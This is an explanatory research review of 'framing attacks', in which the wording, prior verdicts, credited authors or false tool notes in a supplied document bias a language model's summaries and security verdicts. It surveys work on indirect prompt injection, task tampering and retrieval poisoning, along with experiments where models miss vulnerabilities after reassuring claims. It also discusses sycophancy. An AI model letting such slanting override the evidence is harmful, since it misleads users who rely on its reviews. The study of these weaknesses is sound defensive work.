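# Leading-the-witness attacks: biasing language models through the framing of supplied documents

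## What a framing attack is and how it enters a pipeline

A framing attack tries to steer a language model's conclusion through the way a document presents its material. The model reads the document for someone who wants a summary, a score or a recommendation. The attacker is the document's author or someone else who can edit it. Mild words for a serious fault, a verdict placed before the evidence, or a mention of an expert's approval may be enough, without any instruction to the model. The nickname "leading the witness" comes from the courtroom and is not an established technical term. Researchers call much the same thing "biased phrasing", "attacks by content" or "task tampering".

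In an invented example, a company keeps its customers' invoices with a hosting supplier. On 3 March, a faulty configuration change leaves the invoice folder open to anyone with the link from 02:20 until an engineer restores the setting at 08:20. The access logs list 2,050 downloads, 41 of them from addresses nobody recognises, and the first ninety minutes of logs are missing. Nobody has told the customers. The supplier sends the company an incident report containing all of this, and a risk officer at the company asks a language model to summarise it and recommend whether to investigate further.

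The supplier could open the report neutrally: "This report describes a configuration error on 3 March that exposed customer invoices." Or it could write, "This report records a minor configuration matter, now closed." The rest of the report is the same in both versions, so they form a matched pair, which is two inputs with identical evidence and different framing. If the model repeatedly recommends an investigation after the neutral opening and repeatedly advises against one after the other, the opening caused the change.

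### Many authors, one text

A language model produces each answer from a single stretch of text, its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the output of any tools. Ordinary software assembles this text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for an agent, a model that acts through software tools. The context starts with only the system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets rules. The application then adds the user's request. The model answers or calls a tool, for instance to open an email, and the tool's response goes into the context too. This loop repeats until the model treats the task as complete.

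The risk officer's pipeline (the chain of software steps that gathers text, passes it to a model and delivers the result) might join five pieces of text: the system prompt, the task prompt with the officer's request, the email's metadata such as sender and date, the report itself, and the results of a search for earlier incidents. The supplier wrote only the report. The application uses tags, braces, quotation marks and field names to mark where each piece begins and ends. A conventional program reads these marks by strict rules, but a language model has no separate parser and receives them as more text. They usually, though not always, affect how it treats the text they enclose.

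Choi and colleagues put this in a compact notation. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data (the sender's address, which the mail service fills in), U the untrusted data (the body of the email) and A whatever the attacker adds to the body. When a planted command works, the model behaves almost as if the attacker had written part of the instructions:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

In the attack that Choi and colleagues introduce, the added text imitates a trusted field, such as a second email from a colleague, and the model behaves as if the mail service had vouched for it:

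LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

The imitation does not have to be exact. Inexact imitations worked against six models in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests on JSON, a common data format, and in 33.3% to 100% of tests on web-page structure.

A framing attack needs neither confusion. Let N be a neutral opening that carries the same facts as A. The attack works whenever LLM(I, T, U + A) differs reliably from LLM(I, T, U + N). The model may correctly classify the supplier's sentence as untrusted content from an untrusted document and still favor the supplier. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not solve this problem.

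### What the attacker controls

The attacker controls one document that the pipeline reads, but not the task prompt, the system prompt or the model. The pipeline has a legitimate reason to read the document, which might be an incident report, a web page, a CV or the description that accompanies a pull request (a proposed change to shared code).

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, sets some realistic limits on the attacker. The attacker is a genuine participant, such as a vendor, a buyer or an outside contributor to a software project, and writes only where that role normally writes. They write before the model starts work and cannot see its reasoning or alter other people's records. They can foresee which decisions people will consult the document for, but do not know the exact request. The hosting supplier fits this description closely,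 because it can safely assume that somebody will ask how serious the incident was but cannot know whether the question will call for a paragraph, a score out of five or a yes or no.

The attacker wants the agent to complete the task, but with a result that favours the attacker. In one of the benchmark's cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over damaged goods. The platform's order record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence for $1,074.99. An agent misled by this evidence still uses the right tool to refund the right buyer, but it refunds the wrong amount. Zhang and colleagues call this task tampering. It is harder to notice than a hijacked agent doing something nobody asked for.

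### From planted commands to planted documents

Security researchers first approached this subject by studying commands placed in documents. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, so that it obeys the material's author instead of its user. In most earlier work on prompt injection, the attacker was a malicious user typing into the chat box. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application fetches web pages and emails, data becomes hard to separate from instructions, so a stranger can reach the model without opening a session with it. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on applications they had built.

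They also classified the ways an attacker can deliver the text, which include leaving it on a public page or in a code repository for a search to pick up, emailing it to an automated assistant, and tricking a user into pasting it. The harms they listed include manipulated content, such as wrong summaries of documents and search results that omit particular sources. They described causing this harm with a planted prompt, but the supplier with the slanted opening seeks the same result without one.

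Many framing attacks need no delivery trick at all, because the victim hands the document over. The risk officer forwards the report, and a recruiter's software opens every CV. Where the pipeline searches a large collection, though, the document has to win a place. The system converts each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and converts the query in the same way. It then scores every text against the query, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v:

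sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1. The K highest-scoring texts go into the context window and the model never sees the rest.

Retrieval stops more attacks than one might expect. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested malicious text on 11 standard search collections with K set to 5. Natural queries never retrieved the untuned text, but they retrieved it almost every time once it had a short machine-optimised prefix, across eight embedding models. They object, fairly, that many earlier experiments skipped the hardest part by placing the malicious text in the context by hand.

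That barrier is probably lower for framing. The payloads in those tests were instructions with little connection to the query, whereas a slanted incident report is about the incident and uses the words that the risk officer would search for. It should be retrieved about as often as honest documents, although Chang and colleagues did not test this. It may also be easy to get into the collection, since many companies index shared wikis and document stores automatically. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes a case much like the invoice one, in which an adversary poisons the incident notes that a cyber-defence agent retrieves to make its plans.

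### Four ways to tilt one report

The supplier can frame a document using methods other than its opening sentence. Four of these methods differ in what they change and in what is needed to detect them.

| Method | In the incident report | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A line addressed to any AI system, telling it to rate the incident low | A search for text that gives orders to the model |
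| Slanted wording of true facts | The folder was "briefly reachable" | A comparison of the adjectives with the six hours in the log |
| Stated verdict | The matter is "minor" | An independent judgement from the facts alone |
| False evidence | An invented outside review that found no suspicious downloads | A check with the supposed reviewer |

The main distinction in *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) is between malicious instructions and malicious data. The paper illustrates it with two versions of an airline-ticket advertisement. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days, which reads as plain information and is an attack only if the seller is lying. A filter that looks for commands would miss the second advertisement because it contains none. Schlichtkrull's category is broader than framing because it includes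 outright lies as well as bias and omission.

The boundaries are hard to draw in practice. "Now closed" is a verdict if it means that nobody need worry, a true statement if the supplier has closed its own ticket, and false evidence if the ticket is still open. "No further action required" is phrased as a finding but works much like a command. Leaving out any mention of the ninety minutes of missing logs would add no false sentence, but it would change the evidence, so the two reports would no longer be a matched pair. The writer's intention doesn't help to draw the boundaries either, because many honest engineers put their conclusion first and believe the matter is minor, and their reports would mislead a model just as well.

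Zhang and colleagues define an indirect prompt injection as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. The test is the source's authority, not the wording. The supplier is the proper authority on when its engineer restored the setting, so a lie about the time would be misinformation. But it has no authority over whether its customer should investigate, so content that tries to influence that decision is an injection. The request also matters. If the risk officer had asked only what the supplier concluded, "minor and closed" would be the right answer.

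This is a sensible test, and it would count a good deal of framing as injection, a term most researchers still reserve for planted instructions. It works best where a record establishes the right decision, as the order record does for the refund. Zhang and colleagues include a case in their benchmark only if the user's request determines the decision or points to such a record. Incident reports rarely come with a record of how concerned the reader should be, so the benchmark can't score much of the slanting that matters most.

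Both projects measured how often attacks succeed, with very different results. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented scenarios in which a research agent decides whether a dubious document belongs in a summary for its user. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. The most resistant, Claude Sonnet 4, included 61.7%. Every document was an attack, so the figures don't measure how much more readily the models would have included an honest one. Newer models have since replaced those he tested. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on 90 cases and found that about 17% of attacks succeeded without a defence. False claims about the rules, the available actions or the current state of affairs succeeded more often on average than plain statements of what the attacker wanted.

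Differences in models and scoring may explain part of the gap, but what the agents could check probably matters more. The Amazon agents could look up an authoritative record that the user had pointed them to, while Schlichtkrull's agents had only a single document and their own judgment. The risk officer's model is in the same position as Schlichtkrull's agents. Neither experiment isolates the effect of slanted wording of true facts, because most of the attacks in both involve something untrue.

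### Where framing sits among agent attacks

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 taxonomy by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has a separate entry for framing. It sorts hostile content by the part of an agent that the content targets. Content injection traps target perception, for instance through text that is invisible on the rendered page. Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, cognitive state traps target memory and learning, and behavioural control traps target action. Systemic traps exploit the way many agents behave together, and human-in-the-loop traps use the agent against the person supervising it.

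In the taxonomy, framing is a type of semantic manipulation, labelled "Biased Phrasing, Framing & Contextual Priming". The attacker saturates a source with emotive or authoritative-sounding language, such as "the industry-standard solution". SecurityWeek describes a purchasing version in which search results repeatedly praise one supplier and play up doubts about its rivals, making the agent more likely to recommend that supplier. The other methods in the table above belong to different categories. Planted commands fall mostly under content injection and behavioural control, while an invented review in a searchable archive would count as knowledge poisoning, a cognitive state trap.

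The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper itself calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes more theoretical. Its evidence for framing comes mainly from experiments in which researchers varied the wording, order or named author of a text and found that a model's answers changed. These experiments are good evidence that models are susceptible, but much weaker evidence of what a motivated supplier could achieve against a working pipeline.

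### The courtroom comparison

A leading question, such as "The light was red, wasn't it?", suggests its own answer. In the United States, Rule 611(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars such questions on direct examination, when lawyers question their own witnesses. *Is a Closed Ended Question Inherently a Leading Question*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, points out that the rule never defines the term. Lawyers therefore argue about whether a plain yes-or-no question is leading, much as one could argue about whether the word "minor" biases the reader or simply summarizes the facts.

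The form of a question seems to affect how simulated witnesses answer. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) tested five forms of question on a simulated witness, which hedged more when questions were open than when they were leading. It also hedged more on open questions than on closed ones, so the effect may come from how narrow the question is and have little to do with whether it suggests an answer.

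Leading a witness is only a loose comparison for framing attacks. In court, the questioner leads the witness, but here the risk officer asks an open question and the slant comes from the supplier's document. The model is less like a coached witness than a juror reading an exhibit with an argument written on its label. A witness can also check a suggestion against their memory of the event, while the model's only information about 3 March is what the supplier wrote. Finally, opposing counsel hears a leading question and can object to it, but the risk officer may read only the summary and never see the sentence that biased it.

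### Framing, anchoring and halo effects in people

Psychologists documented these effects in people decades ago. The framing effect occurs when describing the same situation differently changes people's judgement. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. The supplier could also change the description without changing the facts, by reporting that 98% of the downloads came from known addresses where a neutral author would write that 2% did not. Calling the incident "minor" is looser framing, because it adds an opinion.

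Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman showed it in 1974 by spinning a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, though everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. In a document, the anchor is a verdict or score that the model reads before it forms its own. Such an anchor may be harder to discount than the wheel's number because a supplier's severity rating carries some information.

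In a halo effect, a favourable impression of one quality makes people judge unrelated qualities more favourably. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a lecturer who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. Similarly, a respected auditor's name on the cover of the incident report could act as an authority cue, making the incomplete logs look more trustworthy than they are.

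None of this shows that language models err for the same reasons people do. Franklin and colleagues suggest a statistical explanation, that loaded language in the context window makes similarly loaded language more likely in the output. That could explain a summary that repeats the word "minor", but it less obviously explains a changed recommendation, where the model has to weigh six hours of exposure and 41 unexplained downloads against one adjective.

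## How wording shifts a verdict when the evidence stays the same

Software security is useful for controlled experiments on framing because researchers can check a model's verdict against a known answer. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, such as a missing check on the length of an input. Public collections pair flawed code with its repaired version, so a researcher can show a model the same code with different text around it and count the correct verdicts.

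### Matched pairs and how to score them

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, treat a vulnerability detector as a function f(C, S). S is a piece of code and C is the context, meaning all the text around the code, including the task prompt. The function returns 1 if the model calls the code vulnerable and 0 if it calls the code safe. For each kind of cue, the researchers wrote a reassuring context C⁺ and an alarming context C⁻ and kept the code and the answer format the same. They count a model as susceptible if, across the whole collection of code,

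Pr[f(C⁺, S) = 1] − Pr[f(C⁻, S) = 1] ≠ 0

In words, the model calls code vulnerable more often in one context than in the other. That alone doesn't show whether the extra alarms are correct, so the researchers measure two gaps. Recall (R) is the share of real vulnerabilities that the model reports, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound samples that it wrongly reports:

ΔR = R₋ − R₊

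ΔFPR = FPR₋ − FPR₊

The subscripts stand for the alarming (−) and reassuring (+) contexts. Llama 3.3, for example, flagged 45.52% of the vulnerable C/C++ samples after a sentence about the harm of missing a flaw, but only 10.57% after a sentence about the benefit of recognising safe code, a recall gap of 34.95 points. Its false positive rate had a slightly larger gap of 36.75 points, from 43.65% after the alarming sentence to 6.90% after the reassuring one.

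A gap can also hide changes that cancel out. When Shahriar and colleagues credited code to either a senior security engineer or a new junior developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall gap of only −0.73 points. Yet it changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable samples, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. *Framing Matters* (2026), which studies how framing affects models' decisions, uses a measure that catches this, the flip rate:

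flip rate = (number of cases where the decision changes) / (number of cases)

Those 27 changes among 435 samples are a flip rate of about 6%. Some may be noise, since a neutral rewording of a prompt can also change an answer. *Framing Matters* therefore includes a baseline of paraphrases with no added slant. Only flips beyond that baseline count as evidence of framing. Shahriar and colleagues had no such baseline, but they tried two wordings of every cue and repeated the experiment three times on a smaller set. The recall gaps had an average standard deviation of 3.33 points between runs, far less than most of the framing effects.

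### The same code in reassuring and alarming contexts

The full experiment tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on code in three programming languages. The C/C++ set contained 435 vulnerable samples and 435 benign ones. The 1,242 Java and 970 Python samples were all vulnerable, so they can be used to measure recall but not the false positive rate.

Shahriar and colleagues use "framing" more narrowly than this report does, to mean how the task and its consequences are worded. Their framing cue had two versions. One was the pair of sentences about consequences that Llama 3.3 received, and the other asked the model either to verify that code follows security guidelines or to identify violations of them. The anchoring cue was an earlier verdict on the code or the result of an automated check. The halo cue described the author as either distinguished or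 unproven.

| Cue | Average change in recall, relative to neutral recall |
|---|---|
| Framing | 33.2% |
| Anchoring | 23.5% |
| Halo | 18.4% |

These figures are relative drops, so a fall from 30% to 20% and a fall from 90% to 60% both count as a third. Models with low neutral recall can therefore score high on this measure after small changes. In percentage points, the C/C++ framing gap averaged 25.15 for the sentences about consequences and 19.62 for the two versions of the task. Of the 144 recall gaps the researchers measured, 133 were statistically significant.

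The warning about the consequences of missed flaws left average recall within a quarter of a point of its neutral level, while the reminder that false alarms cause delays cut it by 25.38 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a request for a security review already implies the danger of a missed flaw, whereas the harm from delay is a new consideration. This asymmetry helps an attacker, who usually wants fewer problems reported.

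Every model responded to framing in the expected direction, but some responded to the other cues in reverse. GPT 5.2 found more vulnerabilities in C/C++ code when it was credited to the senior security engineer rather than the junior developer, by 4.37 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same reversed halo effect in Java, by 9.74 points. GPT 5.2 also found 9.28 points fewer vulnerabilities when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable rather than safe. Mistral Small 3 also reversed its response to an explicit earlier verdict, but not to a passed or failed check. The researchers could not explain these reversals. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the document can't be sure that a prestigious name will help.

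The author's reputation affected verdicts more when a vulnerability took some reasoning to find, such as a division by zero that occurs only in a certain program state, than when it had a recognisable pattern. The average halo gap was 16.97 points for the first group and 8.58 for the second. Anchoring showed a similar difference. This fits the idea that context matters most when the evidence is hard to interpret, though the sentences about consequences affected verdicts on both groups almost equally. Deciding whether 41 unexplained downloads and ninety minutes of missing logs deserve an investigation looks more like the reasoning cases.

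### More alarms without better detection

Precision, the share of a model's reports that are correct, hardly changed in this experiment. Llama 3.3's precision stayed between 50% and 61% across the conditions, while its recall ranged from 10.57% to 85.25%. With equal numbers of vulnerable and sound samples, a model that flags code at random has a precision of 50%.

Recall and false positives rose and fell together, an effect Shahriar and colleagues compare to a volume knob. Across 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, they fitted a line predicting the false-positive gap from the recall gap. Its slope was 0.994, so each extra point of recall came with about one extra point of false positives.

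The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Crediting code to the senior engineer led GPT 5.2 to flag nine vulnerable samples that it had called safe when they were credited to the junior engineer or to no one. It correctly described the flaw in only two of them and was partly right about another two. In one of the other five, the real flaw was an unvalidated input that could crash the program, but the model reported a nonexistent pointer problem, and this still counted as a successful detection.

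### Telling a model that the code is clean

A second controlled experiment used blunter statements. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones from real projects. Each model judged every file under five prompts: a neutral one, a weak and a strong suggestion that the code contained a bug, and a weak and a strong suggestion that it did not. The strong suggestions named the type of vulnerability. The experiment took 14,910 queries.

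The strong claim that the code was bug-free cut GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%, or from 240 files to nine. Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%. The weak version lowered the rate by less than two points for four of the six models, but it cut GPT-4o-mini's to 74.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 68.4% to 14.6%. Suggesting that there was a bug changed little for most models, largely because they already flagged nearly everything.

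The neutral figure of 97.2% is much less impressive given that GPT-4o-mini also flagged 96.8% of the patched files. The framing changed its verdict from vulnerable to safe for almost every file.

### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the criterion, both of which affect a detection rate. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model assesses building damage, defines sensitivity as how well an observer distinguishes signal from noise, and the criterion as how much evidence the observer requires before declaring a signal. The study also notes that when a test contains many positive cases, a looser criterion can raise recall and even accuracy without improving sensitivity.

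Let H be the hit rate (the same as recall), F the false alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) ≈ 1.96. The usual estimates are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is sensitivity, which is zero when the observer cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion c is negative for an observer who reports problems readily and positive for one who demands strong evidence. Both formulas assume that the evidence follows normal curves of equal width.

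For GPT-4o-mini with the neutral prompt, H = 0.972 and F = 0.968:

d′ = 1.91 − 1.85 = 0.06

c = −½ (1.91 + 1.85) ≈ −1.9

With the strong bug-free claim, H = 0.036 and F = 0.020:

d′ = −1.80 − (−2.05) = 0.25

c = −½ (−1.80 − 2.05) ≈ +1.9

The threshold moved across most of the usable scale, while sensitivity (d′) stayed close to zero. The rise in d′ from 0.06 to 0.25 isn't a real improvement, because the second value is based on only nine hits and five false alarms, and each estimate has a standard error of more than 0.2.

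The same calculation for all six models gives the following, with the neutral value first and the value under the strong bug-free claim second:

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.06 → 0.25 | −1.88 → +1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.00 → 0.25 | −0.48 → +1.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 0.19 → 0.12 | −1.76 → −0.04 |
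| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 0.23 → 0.57 | −1.83 → −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 0.23 → 0.40 | −1.58 → −0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 0.54 → 0.66 | −1.45 → −0.89 |

In every case, the framing made the model less willing to report a problem without clearly reducing its ability to tell a flawed file from a repaired one. For GPT-4o-mini and Haiku, this is weak evidence that the framing left this ability intact, because they could barely tell the files apart even without it. Opus is a better test because its sensitivity started higher and did not fall.

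The values of d′ are low partly because the test was very hard. The median file had 707 lines and the median patch changed five of them, so the patched and unpatched versions were nearly identical. Some of the alerts counted as false alarms were also correct. When Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 alerts on patched files by hand, a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the one the patch had fixed. For Opus, the share was 57.5%.

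Sonnet and Opus often flagged vulnerable files for the wrong reason. With the neutral prompt, Sonnet identified the actual vulnerability in only 42.4% of the vulnerable files it flagged, and Opus in 54.0%. With the strong bug-free claim, these shares rose to 58.5% and 61.5%. Multiplying them by the detection rates gives the proportion of all vulnerable files in which each model found the real flaw, which rose from about 41% to 44% for Sonnet and from about 52% to 55% for Opus. On these numbers, the flags that disappeared were mostly ones with the wrong explanation. That is somewhat reassuring, although a wrongly explained flag can still lead a person to inspect the file. The result for GPT-4o-mini is not reassuring, as it correctly identified only eight of the 247 vulnerabilities after the framing.

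A shift in c does not necessarily mean that the model weighs evidence differently, because some models tend to give the same answer however the question is worded. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tested for this by reversing questions, for example by asking whether an action would be unwise instead of wise. Four models mostly answered "no" to both versions. Seven others kept a consistent threshold under all the reversed wordings. Neither code experiment reversed its question, so part of the shift they found could be a growing bias toward the word "no".

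### The words came from the person asking

Both experiments put the framing in the task prompt, which an outside attacker such as the hosting supplier rarely controls. This is the main reason not to use 3.6% to predict the effect a slanted document can have.

Where a claim appears also affects how reasonable it is to believe it. If the person requesting a review says that the code contains no flaw of a certain type, the model may take this as informed testimony or as a hint about the answer they want. The same claim from the code's author deserves less trust. Also, not every pair of prompts in these experiments is strictly matched. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance and looking for violations are different tasks, so a model that finds more violations when asked to look for them may just be following the instruction.

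The results show that users can bias the answer themselves. A risk officer who asks a model to "confirm that we can close this" has framed the matter before the model reads the supplier's report. A supplier has to put the framing in the document. Both teams later tested this with attacks on code-review systems, but there is also evidence from outside software.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Researchers sometimes write up a disappointing clinical trial so that the treatment looks better than the results justify, a practice known as spin. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin affects language models, using 30 pairs of abstracts from an earlier study of doctors and researchers. Each pair described a cancer trial that had found no statistically significant benefit on its main measure, once with spin and once without. The earlier team had kept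 the two versions within 25 words of each other in length and replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A".

In one pair, the spun abstract says treatment A was "as effective as" the alternative, while the rewritten one says it was "not more effective". Both give the same hazard ratio, 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The hazard ratio compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. The interval extends to both sides of 1, so treatment A could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the alternative.

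Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin had raised this rating by 0.71 points among the human experts in the earlier study, and it raised the rating by more in all 22 models. Recognising spin gave the models little protection. Even those that could tell abstracts with spin from those without it with over 80% accuracy when asked, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 97%, were more affected than the experts when they rated the treatment.

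This is much closer to the invoice case than the code experiments are. The slant is in the document, its author has an interest in the outcome, and the person asking the question adds no slant. But the pairs aren't perfectly matched. In the example above, the rewritten version adds figures on deaths and treatment failure and leaves out a favourable but non-significant result, so some of the difference in ratings could come from differences in evidence. The models are also old, and the study doesn't show how large the effect would be in current ones.

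### Stated opinions and direct instructions

A model might also lean towards a view because someone in the context holds it. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared this implicit influence with explicit instruction. It used the term "LLM manipulability" for how far changes in a prompt can steer a model's answers. Its 160 prompts covered ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and each began with the user's opinion. In the implicit condition, a yes-or-no question followed, worded either with or against that opinion. In the explicit condition, the prompt also included an instruction to focus on evidence that either supported or challenged the opinion.

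The design balances the two directions, so a model that ignores the opinion or instruction should still match it half the time. The models followed explicit instructions in 63% to 84% of cases, depending on the topic, and agreed with a stated opinion alone in 43% to 57%. Of the six models, only Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the opinion significantly more than half the time. In the three models with a higher reasoning setting, using it made no systematic difference in either condition.

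A bare opinion therefore did little, even when it came from the user. The prompt that made GPT-4o-mini collapse stated that the code contained no flaw of a given type. That is a claim about the evidence, while "I believe that X" reports a state of mind, which may explain why the results seem at odds. The supplier's "minor configuration matter, now closed" is also a claim about the evidence. Adas and colleagues did not put opinions in third-party documents, so their figures don't show how much weight a model would give to the supplier's view.

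### Why models respond to framing

Some of the response may be sensible. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how common problems are and how much each kind of mistake costs. If correct answers cost nothing, an ideal observer reports a problem when the evidence favours it by a ratio of at least

β* = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Learning that an author is inexperienced might reasonably raise the estimate of P(flawed), and a reminder about delays might raise the assumed harm of a false alarm. Either change would make hits and false alarms rise or fall together, as happened in the code experiments.

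Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models were biased, since closer inspection of sound code should not produce more false alarms. This rules out the possibility that the alarming context made the models more careful, but not that they reasonably changed their threshold for reporting a vulnerability. The size of the effects is a better argument for bias. A mention that false alarms cause delays cut the share of vulnerabilities Llama 3.3 reported from 52% to 11%, which is hard to justify. The distinction between bias and a reasonable change matters less for security, because even a proportionate response to a forged credential gives the attacker what they want.

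Models may learn this habit from their training text. People write more approvingly about experts' work and use milder words for milder problems, so a model that predicts text would learn these associations. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers some experimental support. It separated the effects of pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text), later instruction data and random variation in training, and concluded that pretraining shapes a model's pattern of cognitive biases more than instruction tuning does.

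Later training may still strengthen these biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found three biases to be stronger in instruction-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is plausible. None of the three was framing, anchoring or the halo effect, so the result applies here only by analogy.

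Laubrock (2026) makes a more direct comparison in *Represented but misread*, asking six base models (models after pretraining only) and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and telling them how common AI texts were. If the stated share of AI texts goes from 50% to 80%, the prior odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so an ideal observer's log odds should rise by ln 4, or about 1.39, whatever the text says. The base models adjusted by less than the stated change warranted, and most of the post-trained models by more.

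This suggests that post-training can make a model rely too heavily on information in its context about the case at hand. The evidence comes from only one task, which the models did badly. In the two models whose training stages Laubrock could compare, answers became less accurate during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations. That stage comes before preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, so the result does not point to preference training in particular.

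Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, has the least support of the explanations here. It could account for part of what Alexopoulos and colleagues found, because the bug-free claim was in the user's prompt. But Adas and colleagues directly tested agreement with the user's opinion and found only a small effect. In the medical experiment, the user expressed no opinion, and the models still rated the treatment more highly when the abstract contained spin.

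## Prior verdicts, credited sources and invented evidence

The hosting supplier can do more than choose mild words. It can write that an automated scan rated the exposure low, put its own account under the heading "Independent findings", or attach a report of a forensic review that never took place. Each of these looks like somebody else's judgement, which a sensible reader would normally give some weight. A model that relies on them therefore makes a more forgivable mistake than one influenced by mild wording.

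### False reports from a trusted tool

A static analyser looks for faults in source code without running it. Some security tools ask a language model to decide which of an analyser's findings are real. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when those findings are false. Their false findings concern particular lines, so the model can check them, whereas Shahriar and colleagues' anchoring cue, which cut recall by 23.5% on average, was a verdict on a whole piece of code.

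They took C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection that pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions. Their own analyser wrote notes on each risky operation in a function, such as reading from an array. A note could be an assurance, which names a check that protects the operation, or an alarm, which names a protection that is missing. Models audited the functions under up to six conditions:

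- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about code that the patch touched
- only true alarms about other code
- false assurances, on vulnerable functions
- false alarms, on patched functions

One false assurance cites line 12 as the check that an index is not negative, but line 12 only returns an error value, so anyone who reads the function can see that the assurance is false. The study covered 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

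Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two points in both configurations tested. False assurances had a larger effect. DeepSeek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when it had the true notes about the relevant code, but 64% when false assurances replaced the warnings in those notes. This drop combines the loss of a true warning with the addition of a false assurance. On patched functions, false alarms raised the model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

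Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

To compare the two kinds of lie, they measured how far each one moved verdicts towards its own claim:

Δ(assurance) = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

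A = Δ(assurance) − Δ(alarm)

The first line uses vulnerable functions and the second uses patched ones. If the notes only made a model more or less willing to report problems, the two shifts would be about equal and A would be close to zero. Across the seven later models, A averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). A model that already flags nearly everything has little room to respond to an alarm, which could inflate A, but that can't explain why false alarms moved verdicts away from "vulnerable", by 0.06 on average.

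The models' answers suggest a reason for the asymmetry. DeepSeek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but in only 28% of its answers to false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore catch most of the false assurances, but usually didn't check them unless asked. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm leads a model to inspect a line and an assurance leads it to move on. They compare this with automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a machine's report instead of checking for themselves.

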